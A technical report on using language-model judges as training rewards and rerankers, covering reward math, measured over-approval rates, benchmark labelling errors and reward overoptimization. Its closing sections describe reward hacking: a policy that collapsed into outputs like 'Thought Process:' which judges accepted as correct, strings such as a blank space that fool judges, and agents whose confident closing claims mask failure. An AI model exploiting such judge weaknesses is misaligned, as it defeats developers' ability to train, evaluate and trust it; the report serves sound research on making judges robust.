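# Language-model judges as rewards: why they approve flawed work, what training and reranking make of it, and what helps

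## How a language model's verdict becomes a reward

A language-model judge is a language model that receives a task and a candidate output and returns a verdict or a score. A candidate is one answer, action or trajectory (the record of an agent's steps). Researchers first used judges to compare chatbots. They now also use judges to train models, by turning each verdict into a reward, and to pick which of several answers or actions a system will use. The policy is the model being trained or the agent whose work the judge grades.

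In reinforcement learning, the policy produces outputs, something scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. For some tasks, a program can do the scoring by comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the known one, or by running a test suite on submitted code. In the documentation for its training toolkit NeMo Gym, NVIDIA recommends such deterministic checks wherever they exist because they are faster, cheaper and more stable. Much of what people want from a language model can't be checked this way. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rewrites search queries for a financial services firm, where only a subject-matter expert can say whether a rewrite is good, and experts' time is scarce. According to the survey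 *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), many tasks for agents that operate a computer through its screen are also too ambiguous for fixed rules.

Training requires more grades than people could supply. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies for up to 1,200 steps with a batch size of 1,024, which produces over a million responses to grade. A judge can supply those grades without human labels, but Liu and colleagues set aside as many GPU machines to host their reasoning judges as to train the policy. *JURY-RL* (2026) also notes that verdicts shift with the wording of the judge's prompt and that the judge's biases can pass into the policy.

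### Reward models and prompted judges

The older way to automate human grading is to train a reward model, a model that learns from preference data to output a numerical score for a response. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers took a fine-tuned language model, removed the final layer that turns its internal state into words, and trained what remained to output a single number. The training data were comparisons: a person had seen several responses to the same prompt and preferred some to others. The standard loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. If r⁺ is the score of the response the person preferred and r⁻ the score of the other, then

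loss = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The term inside the logarithm is the probability that the model assigns to the human's choice. When the preferred response scores 2 points higher, that probability is about 0.88 and the loss is small (0.13). When it scores 2 points lower, the probability falls to 0.12 and the loss rises to 2.13. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. A reward model therefore learns which of two responses people would like better, but not whether either is good enough, and anyone who wants an accept-or-reject decision from it has to choose a cut-off.

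A prompted judge needs no preference training. The developer gives an ordinary language model instructions ("evaluate the response for accuracy and helpfulness, explain briefly, then give a verdict"), the task and the candidate, and reads its reply. Generative reward models fall between prompted judges and scalar reward models. Developers train them to write out a judgment before giving a preference, and *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) lists them as a separate family. This report counts them as judges because they read a task and a candidate and reply in text. The field uses "judge" loosely, and Liu and colleagues also apply "LLM-judge" to reward models.

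Whether prompted judges or trained reward models give the better training signal has changed as the models have changed. The textbook reports that judges tend to trail trained reward models on benchmarks built to test reward models, but judges can do better in actual training. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy on everyday user requests with different sources of reward. The policy's win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 was 77.1% with a prompted judge of the same size, against 71.2% and 72.3% with two reward models and 65.1% before training. Much of the judge's lead disappears under the benchmark's correction for response length (71.4% against 70.9% and 68.6%). AlpacaEval also uses a language model to pick the winners, so the figures measure how often another judge prefers the policy's responses.

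### What the judge receives, and what it returns

A pointwise judge grades one candidate at a time, while a pairwise judge picks the better of two. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) summarises earlier findings that comparing two responses brings a judge closer to human opinion, but that pairwise judges are influenced more by superficial traits such as length and tone, while pointwise judges are fooled more easily by responses written to deceive them. Pairwise judges are also sensitive to the order of the two candidates. *From Generation to Judgment*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), describes the common remedy of asking twice with the order swapped and recording a tie if the answers conflict.

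In training, the choice between pointwise and pairwise judging usually depends on the number of calls to the judge. Scoring eight responses to a prompt takes eight pointwise calls, but comparing every pair takes 28, or 56 if each pair is judged in both orders. Liu and colleagues used pointwise scoring for most of their experiments for this reason. A pairwise judge may also correctly pick the better of two bad answers without indicating that both are bad. Only a judge that can reject a candidate without comparing it to another can be said to approve too much, so pointwise verdicts matter most in what follows.

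Judges also differ in whether they receive a correct answer. When the prompt includes a reference answer, much of the judge's work is comparing the candidate with it. A judge without a reference has to work out whether the candidate is right, which can be as hard as doing the task. Laboratories mix the approaches. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes three sources of reward in one stage of training: fixed rules where they apply, a prompted 72-billion-parameter model that scores responses against a reference answer, and, for the broader range of requests that have no reference, a reward model trained on human preferences. Developers can also give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria to check one by one, which describes what a good response should contain without supplying one.

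### From the judge's text to a number

A judge writes text, and an optimiser needs a number. NVIDIA's tutorial follows one verdict the whole way. Its example trains a policy not to refuse harmless requests, such as "How do I kill a Linux process?", and it works as follows:

1. The policy writes its response. If the response is empty, the reward is 0 and no judge call takes place.
2. The program pastes the request and the response into a fixed template, which asks the judge to analyse the response and finish with one of two labels, "complied" or "refused", in a set format.
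3. It sends the template to the judge at temperature zero, the setting that makes the reply as repeatable as possible.
4. It searches the reply for the two labels. "Complied" becomes a reward of 1 and "refused" a reward of 0. If both labels occur, the earlier one counts.
5. If neither occurs, the reward is 0.5.

These details determine what the policy is rewarded for. Because the earlier label counts, the policy gets a reward of 1 when the judge writes the "complied" label in its reasoning and then concludes the opposite. The default of 0.5 can also favor bad responses. On a prompt where the judge rejects most responses, a response that garbles the judge's reply scores higher than one that plainly fails. In this example, a judge call that fails because of a timeout or server error also scores 0.5. NVIDIA advises new projects to log such failures separately and exclude them from the results,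 since a failed call is not evidence of a flaw in the policy's work.

Judges produce unreadable replies often enough to matter. Liu and colleagues first trained small models to act as reasoning judges by imitating a larger judge's reasoning and scores. After this training, 5–10% of their replies were malformed, with text that repeated itself or never stopped. Reinforcement learning then brought the rate below 1%.

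The judge can give a grade instead of a yes or no. Liu and colleagues had theirs score responses from 0 to 9, and used the expected score rather than the digit the judge printed. The expected score is s = Σ x·p(x), where p(x) is the probability the judge assigns to score x. Suppose 7 is the most likely score for two responses, with a probability of 0.6 for each. If the remaining 0.4 is on 8 for the first response and on 5 for the second, their expected scores are 7.4 and 6.2. The printed digit would be the same for both, so the optimiser would not favour either one.

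### Where the number goes

Reinforcement learning is the most far-reaching use of a judge's verdicts, because they shape the policy's parameters. Filtering also shapes the parameters, but less directly. The developer samples many outputs and fine-tunes the model on those that pass. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, calls this rejection sampling fine-tuning and uses the correctness of the final answer as the filter. Where no answer key exists, a judge can do the filtering, and Li and colleagues cite several projects in which language models select training data this way.

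A judge can also steer a trained model's output without changing the model. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N candidates and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In live supervision, the judge evaluates work that is still under way. Li and colleagues describe agents that consult a judge about candidate actions or reasoning steps, including which tool to call, before going on. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method, beam search, on medical and scientific questions in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. The policy writes several continuations of a partial answer, the judge scores each from 0 to 100 for how promising it is, and only the best go forward. When a judge is used this way, a wrong verdict spoils one answer or action, whereas a wrong verdict in training also affects answers to prompts that the judge never graded.

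### A group of eight responses

Most of the training experiments in this field use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. The policy answers the same prompt several times, often eight, and GRPO scores each response against the others in its group. For response i with reward rᵢ, the advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

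Every token in the response receives this advantage. Training makes those tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the judge accepts six of eight responses (reward 1) and rejects two (reward 0). The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each accepted response has an advantage of about +0.58 and each rejected one about −1.73. If three of the six accepted responses are wrong, they get the same +0.58 as the correct ones, because the advantage is calculated only from the judge's rewards. If all eight responses are wrong and the judge accepts one, that response gets an even larger advantage, +2.65, and the policy becomes more likely to produce it and less likely to produce the other seven, which were no worse.

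If the judge accepts all eight, every reward is 1 and the mean is 1, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, and *ExTra* (2026) notes that GRPO by convention sets the advantages to zero in this case to avoid dividing by zero. The policy therefore learns nothing from the rewards on this prompt, and only the optional penalty for drifting too far from its starting point can still change it.

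In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) worked out how the training signal shrinks as a group's verdicts approach unanimity. With yes-or-no rewards and k acceptances in a group of G, the update points from the rejected responses towards the accepted ones, and its length scales with √(k(G − k))/G. For a group of eight, this factor is 0.5 when the verdicts split evenly, 0.33 when they split seven to one, and zero when they all agree. Using a collection of 215,608 maths problems with known solve rates, Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous and so produce no update.

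An automatic checker did the marking there, so a unanimous pass meant that all eight answers were right and there was little left to learn. When a judge passes every answer, several may still be flawed, and training loses the contrast between good and bad answers that could have corrected them. *DAPO* (2025) introduced a widely known remedy for silent groups: sample extra prompts and discard those with unanimous results. This keeps the training batch full, but it cannot restore a distinction that the judge failed to make. Finer grades help somewhat. When Zhang and colleagues replaced true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10, the share of groups with identical rewards fell in seven of eight settings.

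### Two ways to be wrong

A judge that accepts or rejects can make two different mistakes, and the table gives the standard names for them.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate is correct** | True positive. Share of correct candidates: the true positive rate (TPR) | False negative. Share of correct candidates: 1 − TPR |
| **Candidate is flawed** | False positive. Share of flawed candidates: the false positive rate (FPR) | True negative. Share of flawed candidates: the true negative rate (TNR), equal to 1 − FPR |

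Filling in the table requires labeling each candidate as correct or incorrect, and on open-ended tasks those labels are estimates. Zhang and colleagues, for example, labeled candidates by the majority vote of three stronger models, so their rates measure agreement with those models.

Overall accuracy can hide a judge's failure to reject flawed work. If 80 of 100 candidates are correct, a judge that accepts them all is right 80% of the time, with a perfect TPR and a TNR of zero. Over-approval is a judge's systematic tendency to accept flawed candidates while rarely rejecting correct ones; some papers call it agreement bias or agreeableness bias. It differs from noise, which would also make the judge reject many correct candidates.

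The harm from a given error rate depends on how often the policy is right. If half of the policy's responses to a prompt are correct, a hypothetical judge with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 60% accepts 77.5% of them, and 39% of those it accepts are flawed. On a harder prompt, where one response in ten is correct, 85% of those it accepts are flawed. The judge also removes the training signal from some groups of responses by giving every response the same verdict. With half the responses correct, a perfect checker would give the same verdict to all eight responses in fewer than 1% of groups of eight, while this judge would accept all eight in about 13%.

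## How often judges approve flawed work

Researchers measure a judge's TPR and TNR by giving it finished work of known quality and counting its verdicts. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that carry out transactions in conversation, points out that most validations of judges instead report how closely the judge agrees with human preferences. That figure doesn't show which failures the judge misses. Two studies from 2025 counted the missed failures, one in the work of agents that operate websites and desktop software, the other in feedback to programming students. In both, judges recognised good work far more reliably than bad work.

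### Agents on websites and desktops

In *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025), Andrade, Cha and colleagues tested judges on about 1,300 agent runs from two benchmarks. VisualWebArena has 910 tasks on simulated websites, and OSWorld has 369 tasks in ordinary desktop applications. An agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the web runs and succeeded in 47% of them. UI-TARS-1.5, a model specialised in operating screens, produced the desktop runs and succeeded in 22%. The judge received the task and the run's screenshots and actions in order, and answered "success", "partial success" or "failure". Only "success" counted as acceptance. The benchmarks' own scripts determined whether a run had actually succeeded by inspecting the state of the website or computer.

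Across 14 model configurations, TPR ranged from 80% to 96% and TNR from 34% to 78%. Every one of them was better at accepting successes than at rejecting failures. These six show the spread:

| Judge | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96% | 34% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 44% |
| Qwen3-235B | 93% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 64% |
| GPT-5, with extended reasoning | 86% | 78% |

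Some of the failures were easy to see. One agent had to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. It searched for the product, clicked the first result and put it in the cart, but didn't sort by price or check out. The judge accepted the run and wrote a justification. In another case the judge accepted an answer that nothing in the run supported.

Random error can't explain these results. Andrade and colleagues drew 7,280 verdicts on web runs. The verdicts were correct 91% of the time on successful runs but only 48% of the time on failed ones. Taking the most common of eight verdicts raised the true negative rate (TNR), the share of failed runs judged as failures, from 47% to 48% on web runs. Their two-step prompt raised TNR for every model they tried but did not remove the problem.

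The study also sums up the direction of a judge's errors in two numbers. For run i, let r̂ᵢ be the verdict and rᵢ* the truth, each 0 or 1, and let dᵢ = r̂ᵢ − rᵢ*. A wrong acceptance gives +1, a wrong rejection −1 and a correct verdict 0. Then

bias = the average of dᵢ over all runs,

distance skewness = 1 − Σᵢⱼ |dᵢ − dⱼ| / Σᵢⱼ |dᵢ + dⱼ|.

Bias is the share of runs wrongly accepted minus the share wrongly rejected. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge on OSWorld, those shares were about 29% and under 1%, so the bias was 28 points. Skewness is zero if the two kinds of error are equally common. If the judge's only errors are wrong acceptances, skewness equals their share of all runs. On OSWorld it was 27 points. Unlike TPR and TNR, both bias and skewness depend on the share of runs that failed. A judge that accepts everything has a bias of only 5 points if 5% of the runs failed.

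### Feedback on student programs

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had language models write feedback to help high-school students fix Python programs that didn't work. A script can't grade this kind of feedback. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 programs from 69 assignments, and the same fourteen judged all of it. Human experts labeled the feedback from six of the models, 5,973 items in total. An item was invalid if it suggested an incorrect change or referred to code that wasn't in the program, and only 453 items (about 7.5%) were invalid.

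Most of the fourteen judges accepted over 96% of the valid items and rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. The clearest exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rejected 53.5% of the invalid items but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones, the lowest share of any judge.

Because only 7.5% of these items are invalid, a judge that accepts 96% of valid items (TPR) and rejects 25% of invalid ones (TNR) still gives the right verdict on 90.7% of them. A program that accepted every item would be right on 92.5%.

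The errors also made it hard to compare the models that wrote the feedback. Human experts rated 92.8% of the items from Qwen Coder Plus as valid, but the fourteen judges' estimates ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%. Jain and colleagues reduced such errors with a voting rule and a regression. Their study covers one kind of task, and 9.7% of the judges' outputs had no usable verdict, often because a field in the reply was missing or didn't match the feedback.

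### What an approval is worth

A developer who trains on approved work, or lets an agent act on it, needs to know how much of it is correct. Let s be the share of all candidates that are correct. The judge accepts a share TPR of those and a share FPR of the rest, so

share approved = s·TPR + (1 − s)·FPR,

share of approved candidates that are correct = s·TPR / (s·TPR + (1 − s)·FPR).

On OSWorld, 22% of runs succeeded (s). Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the judge, approved 97% of the successful runs (TPR) and rejected 63% of the failed ones (TNR), so it wrongly approved the other 37% (FPR). Correct approvals were 0.22 × 0.97 = 21% of all runs, and wrong approvals were 0.78 × 0.37 = 29%. The judge approved about half of all runs, and about 43% of those had succeeded, so fine-tuning on the approved runs would mean training on more failures than successes.

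| Work judged | Correct before judging | TPR | FPR | Approved | Correct among approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld runs (Andrade and colleagues) | 22% | 97% | 37% | 50% | 43% |
| VisualWebArena runs (Andrade and colleagues) | 47% | 90% | 53% | 70% | 60% |
| Student feedback (Jain and colleagues), at a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25% | 92.5% | 96% | 75% | 94% | 94% |

The same formula is simpler in terms of odds, because an approval multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by TPR/FPR. This ratio is 2.6 on OSWorld, 1.7 on VisualWebArena and 1.3 for the student feedback. A judge that accepts everything has a ratio of 1, so its approvals carry no information. Once the TPR is high, rejecting more flawed work improves the ratio more than accepting more correct work does. Raising the TPR from 90% to 100% increases the ratio by only a ninth, while halving the FPR doubles it.

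The calculation holds only if TPR and FPR were measured on work similar to the work being judged. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rates can depend on the runs it evaluates, so rates measured on one agent can't in general be assumed to hold for another. The same problem arises when training a policy, because its outputs change from step to step.

### What makes over-approval worse

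Weaker judges approve more flawed work. Down the table of judges, TPR/FPR rises from 1.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 3.9 for GPT-5, so the stronger judges are better at telling success from failure, not just stricter. Larger models don't always catch more flawed work. Qwen3-235B had a TNR of 51%, against 57% for the much smaller Qwen3-32B. Extended reasoning raised the TNR of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 55% to 64%, but that of Qwen3-235B only from 51% to 53%.

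Andrade and colleagues also report that over-approval is more severe when the agent is stronger. This is plausible, since a capable agent's failures often look much like successes, but their two main sets of runs differ in more than the agent. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison, with human labels for 931 runs by four agents that operate Android phones. Its figures imply that judges built on four other companies' models wrongly accepted failed runs by the most successful agent, which was built on GPT-5-mini, about 12.5 percentage points more often than failed runs by the other three.

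In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft and Browserbase compared the judges supplied with three web benchmarks against a new judge of their own. Among the Online-Mind2Web runs that the new judge rejected, the supplied judge accepted 23% of those by the small agent Fara-7B and 49% of those by GPT-5. This gap offers only tentative further support, because the new judge also rejects some good runs, which could account for much of the gap. On a human-labeled sample from this benchmark, it rejected 31% of the successes and accepted 8% of the failures. If those rates hold for both agents, about 40% of the GPT-5 runs it rejected were really successes, compared with about 5% of the Fara-7B runs it rejected.

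The choice of labels has a smaller effect. When Andrade and colleagues removed the "partial success" label, leaving only "success" and "failure", the judge's TNR fell from 47% to 36% on the web and from 63% to 61% on the desktop. This is probably because, without a label for half-finished runs, the judge often counts them as successes.

Judges also become more lenient when they check many rules at once. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had six judges decide whether 500 exchanges between users and AI systems broke rules from a set of 57, taken from OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Each judge saw the rules together in one prompt and also one at a time in separate calls. The two procedures should agree, because an exchange that breaks any single rule breaks the set. They disagreed on roughly 10–30%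 of exchanges with two rules and on 40–80% with all 57.

In one example from Liao and colleagues, a user who has been drinking asks whether to take over driving from someone who is more drunk, and the AI system urges the user to do so. GPT-OSS-120B judged that the response broke the rule against encouraging illicit behavior when it was given only that rule. When given all 57 rules, it found no violation, reasoning that the response encouraged safe behavior.

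Part of the increase comes from the number of checks. With an independent false-alarm rate of only 2% per check, a judge making 57 separate checks would flag 68% of harmless exchanges at least once. Comparing the verdicts rule by rule avoids this problem, but the leniency remains. Depending on the judge, verdicts shifted significantly for 65–79% of the rules, almost always towards finding fewer violations. The leniency came from these individual verdicts rather than from how the judges combined them, since their overall verdict almost always matched the individual verdicts in the same reply.

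This experiment had no correct answers to compare the verdicts with, so it measures a change in leniency rather than an error rate. Some of the largest shifts were on style rules such as "Be warm", where the lenient reading may well be the better one. But verdicts also shifted on rules that OpenAI gives the highest authority, including one about preventing imminent harm.

### Self-preference, position bias and confident claims

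Over-approval differs from the judge biases that researchers have studied longest. Position bias, the tendency to favor a candidate because of where it appears, can't arise when the judge sees only one candidate. Self-preference, a model's tendency to favor its own output, can't be the main cause of over-approval in the agent study, because the judges did not read text written by the agents and often came from a different model family.

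Wang and colleagues tested for self-preference by checking whether a judge was more lenient towards failed runs from its own model family than other judges were towards the same runs. The judge built on Qwen2.5-VL was 8.8 points harsher on its own family. GPT-5-mini was 2.1 points more lenient, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. With the simplest judging method, GPT-5-mini's difference was 11 points, but this estimate comes from only 56 failed runs and has a wide margin of error.

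*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes bias from error. A judge is biased if irrelevant features, such as length, a confident tone or a cited authority, change its verdict on work of the same quality. It makes an error if it lacks the knowledge or reasoning to assess the work's quality. Either can cause over-approval.

In some settings, judges seem to approve flawed work in large part because the agent confidently claims success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested five judge models on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. It measured AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a higher failure score to a randomly chosen run that failed while looking successful than to a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives 0.5, and no judge exceeded 0.65. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet did slightly worse with the full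 task specification (0.632) than without it (0.640). The judges also gave higher failure scores to agents that admitted failure than to agents that failed but appeared to succeed.

More capable judges resist irrelevant features better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested eight judges on LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 pairs of responses designed to mislead. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest judge, changed its verdict on 32% of pairs when the two responses swapped places, while models from the Chinese company MiniMax did so on 12–15%. The bias towards responses padded with empty text was 55% for Qwen3-1.7B and about 13% for the MiniMax models. However, none of nine comparisons between one MiniMax release and the next showed a significant change in accuracy.

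Reasoning before the verdict also helps. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, found that it raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B by about 10 points. It also raised the consistency of the model's verdicts when irrelevant details changed, from about 85% to 91% on average. Even with reasoning, the smallest model they tried, with 0.6 billion parameters, got under half of the hard chat comparisons right, which is worse than chance.

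These tests use pairs of responses, so good results on them say little about over-approval.

### Errors in the answer key

The figures for agents depend on the benchmarks' scripts, which are also sometimes wrong. If a script records a successful run as a failure, a judge that rightly accepts the run appears to approve flawed work. Before measuring the judges, Andrade and colleagues repaired such faults in VisualWebArena, including errors in comparing text, wrong annotations and requirements that differed from the task's. The repaired scripts agreed almost perfectly with human labels from another project, so the TNR of 47% on web runs is well supported.

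The OSWorld figures are less secure. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judges, also uses OSWorld runs, but its developers checked each label by hand because the scripts can't capture every detail. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used two language models and human reviewers to re-examine 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. It found 15.3% of these verdicts wrong, because either the agent had done the task or the task was broken. Eight of the 57 OSWorld runs (14%) had succeeded.

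Suppose that 14% of the OSWorld runs that scripts recorded as failures in Andrade and colleagues' study were actually successes, and that the judge accepted 97% of them, as it did with other successes. Its true FPR would then be about 27%, instead of the 37% measured against the scripts. The agent's success rate would be 33% instead of 22%, and 64% of the runs the judge approved would be correct, instead of 43%.

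This correction is rough because it rests on 57 runs by other agents, and because Dong and colleagues did not check the runs that the benchmarks had recorded as successes. Errors in those records would affect the figures differently, since a judge that rejects a run wrongly recorded as a success counts as too strict. Andrade and colleagues, for example, describe scripts that pass an agent for buying the first search result when the task was to buy the cheapest product.

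Human labels are open to dispute too. When Rosset and colleagues showed their annotators the new judge's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether a task had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. Some annotators may have deferred to the judge, but the result suggests that people also overlook failures. Rosset and colleagues also reviewed a sample of 30 runs that experts for another benchmark had labeled successful, and considered eight of them failures.

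### Judges measured in 2026

Two sets of human-labeled runs by Fara-7B, one of 140 and one of 106, let Rosset and colleagues test what a better model does for an existing judge. They took two widely used judging methods for web agents, WebVoyager and WebJudge, and replaced the original models with GPT-5.2:

| Judging method | Model | Failures accepted (140 runs / 106 runs) | Successes rejected (140 runs / 106 runs) |
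|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% |

With GPT-5.2, both methods approved flawed work much less often, but they also rejected good work more often. On the set of 140 runs, they rejected about half of the successes. Their approvals were still stronger evidence of success than before. For WebVoyager on this set, TPR/FPR rose from 1.7 to 5.6. Rosset and colleagues' own judge accepted only 1% and 8% of the failures in the two sets, and rejected just under a third of the successes in each.

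Not all the judges in the phone study over-approved. Nine of the 30 were better at rejecting failures than at accepting successes. Wang and colleagues built the judges by combining six judging methods with five models. They report each judge's TPR and its balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and TNR, so the TNR can be calculated. It ranges from 60% to 94%. The most accurate judge, built on Gemini 3 Flash, had a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 85%.

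GPT-5-mini could be better at approving successful runs or at rejecting failed ones, depending on the judging method. Given a simple prompt and screenshots from the whole run, it approved 95% of successful runs (TPR) and rejected 86% of failed ones (TNR). With a method that splits the task into sub-goals and requires evidence for each, it approved 64% of successful runs and rejected 94% of failed ones.

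Some differences between models remained whichever judging method was used. Wang and colleagues looked at runs that at least four of the five methods taken from earlier benchmarks had judged wrongly. With Qwen2.5-VL, 71 of the 78 such runs were failures that the judge had accepted, compared with only 18 of 48 with GPT-5-mini. In 27 of Qwen's 71 wrong acceptances, the agent had ignored a condition, such as finding the *nearest* parking lot, and in another 27 it had done only part of the task. In the other 17, the screen merely resembled the one that a successful run would have reached.

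All the models in these two comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do. Weak judges also sometimes find fault with sound work. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a judge that assessed only the outcome raised false alarms on 33% of faultless agent runs, and an 8-billion-parameter judge that checked each step raised false alarms on all of them.

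## How reinforcement learning finds and amplifies a judge's mistakes

Training makes the policy produce more of the responses the judge accepts, so a flaw the judge accepts can appear in one response in fifty at the start and in most of them a few dozen steps later.

### The true score rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI measured this effect on reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, before prompted judges were common. They needed far more quality ratings than people could provide, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT project instead and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and recorded the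 gold scores of the policy's responses, without using those scores to train the policy.

The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose with it for a while, reached a peak and then fell. Two formulas describe the gold score R, measured from its starting level. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, which measures how far the policy's outputs have moved:

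best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α is the benefit of early optimisation and β is the rate at which that benefit wears off. With best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their peaks came later and were higher. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data with up to 1,000 candidates per prompt, and it still fit when they extended the test to 60,000.

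Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, a response that scores one point higher is better on average by Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)) of a point, or half a point when the variances are equal. The true score would rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may have learned from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Over-approval can do damage for the same reason, because its errors are systematic and the policy can learn to exploit them.

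In these experiments, the optional penalty for drifting away from the original policy worked like stopping training early. It ended the drift sooner but did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the original policy, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. A larger policy did not make the problem worse, as the gold scores of a 6-billion-parameter policy and a 1.2-billion-parameter one peaked at almost the same distance.

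How far a policy can safely move depends on how many comparisons the proxy was trained on. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Beyond K ≈ log M, further optimisation brings no more real improvement and may make the policy worse. Because this limit grows logarithmically, ten times as many comparisons extend the useful range by only about 2.3 units of KL divergence.

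These formulas describe reward models trained on preference data. A prompted judge has no such training set, and nobody has shown that its errors follow the same curves. Even so, policies trained against prompted judges have gone wrong in a similar way, sometimes much more abruptly.

### A policy that stopped answering

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, came across the problem when a training run collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, using the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The judge received the question, the response and the correct answer, and output yes or no. The responses from the model being trained shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The researchers then gave the trained model 5,000 new questions. Its whole response was "Thought Process:" in 94% of cases and "Let's solve this problem step by step." in another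 3%. The judge marked about 90% of these responses as correct.

This judge was given the correct answer and only had to compare the response with it. It reached 94% accuracy on VerifyBench, a benchmark for judges that receive a reference answer, and agreed closely with human graders. Those tests contain the kinds of answers that models ordinarily give, so they could not have shown how the judge would treat a response with no answer in it.

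Zhao and colleagues then tested other judges with ten responses of this kind: a blank space, three punctuation marks, three English openers such as "Solution", and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They gave each one as the answer to the questions in five benchmarks, three in maths and two covering general subjects. Every acceptance was a false positive. The last column shows the highest false-positive rate for any one response on any one benchmark.

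| Judge | Average FPR | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge (trained to grade) | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier (trained to grade) | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM (trained to grade) | 1.1% | 11.5% |

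In training, a judge's worst case matters more than its average across the ten strings, because a policy can use a single reliable string every time. General-Verifier looks fairly safe on average, yet it accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer on 87% of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted a blank space on 58% of the problems in the MATH benchmark. These models date from 2025 or earlier. Zhao and colleagues brought the rates close to zero by retraining judges on examples of empty responses.

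Larger judges were not reliably safer. Among Qwen2.5 models, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters had fairly low false positive rates and judged ordinary answers well, but false positive rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The researchers suspect that the largest models solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of the candidate's. In line with this, the 72-billion-parameter judge produced almost no false positives on maths when the prompt left out the question.

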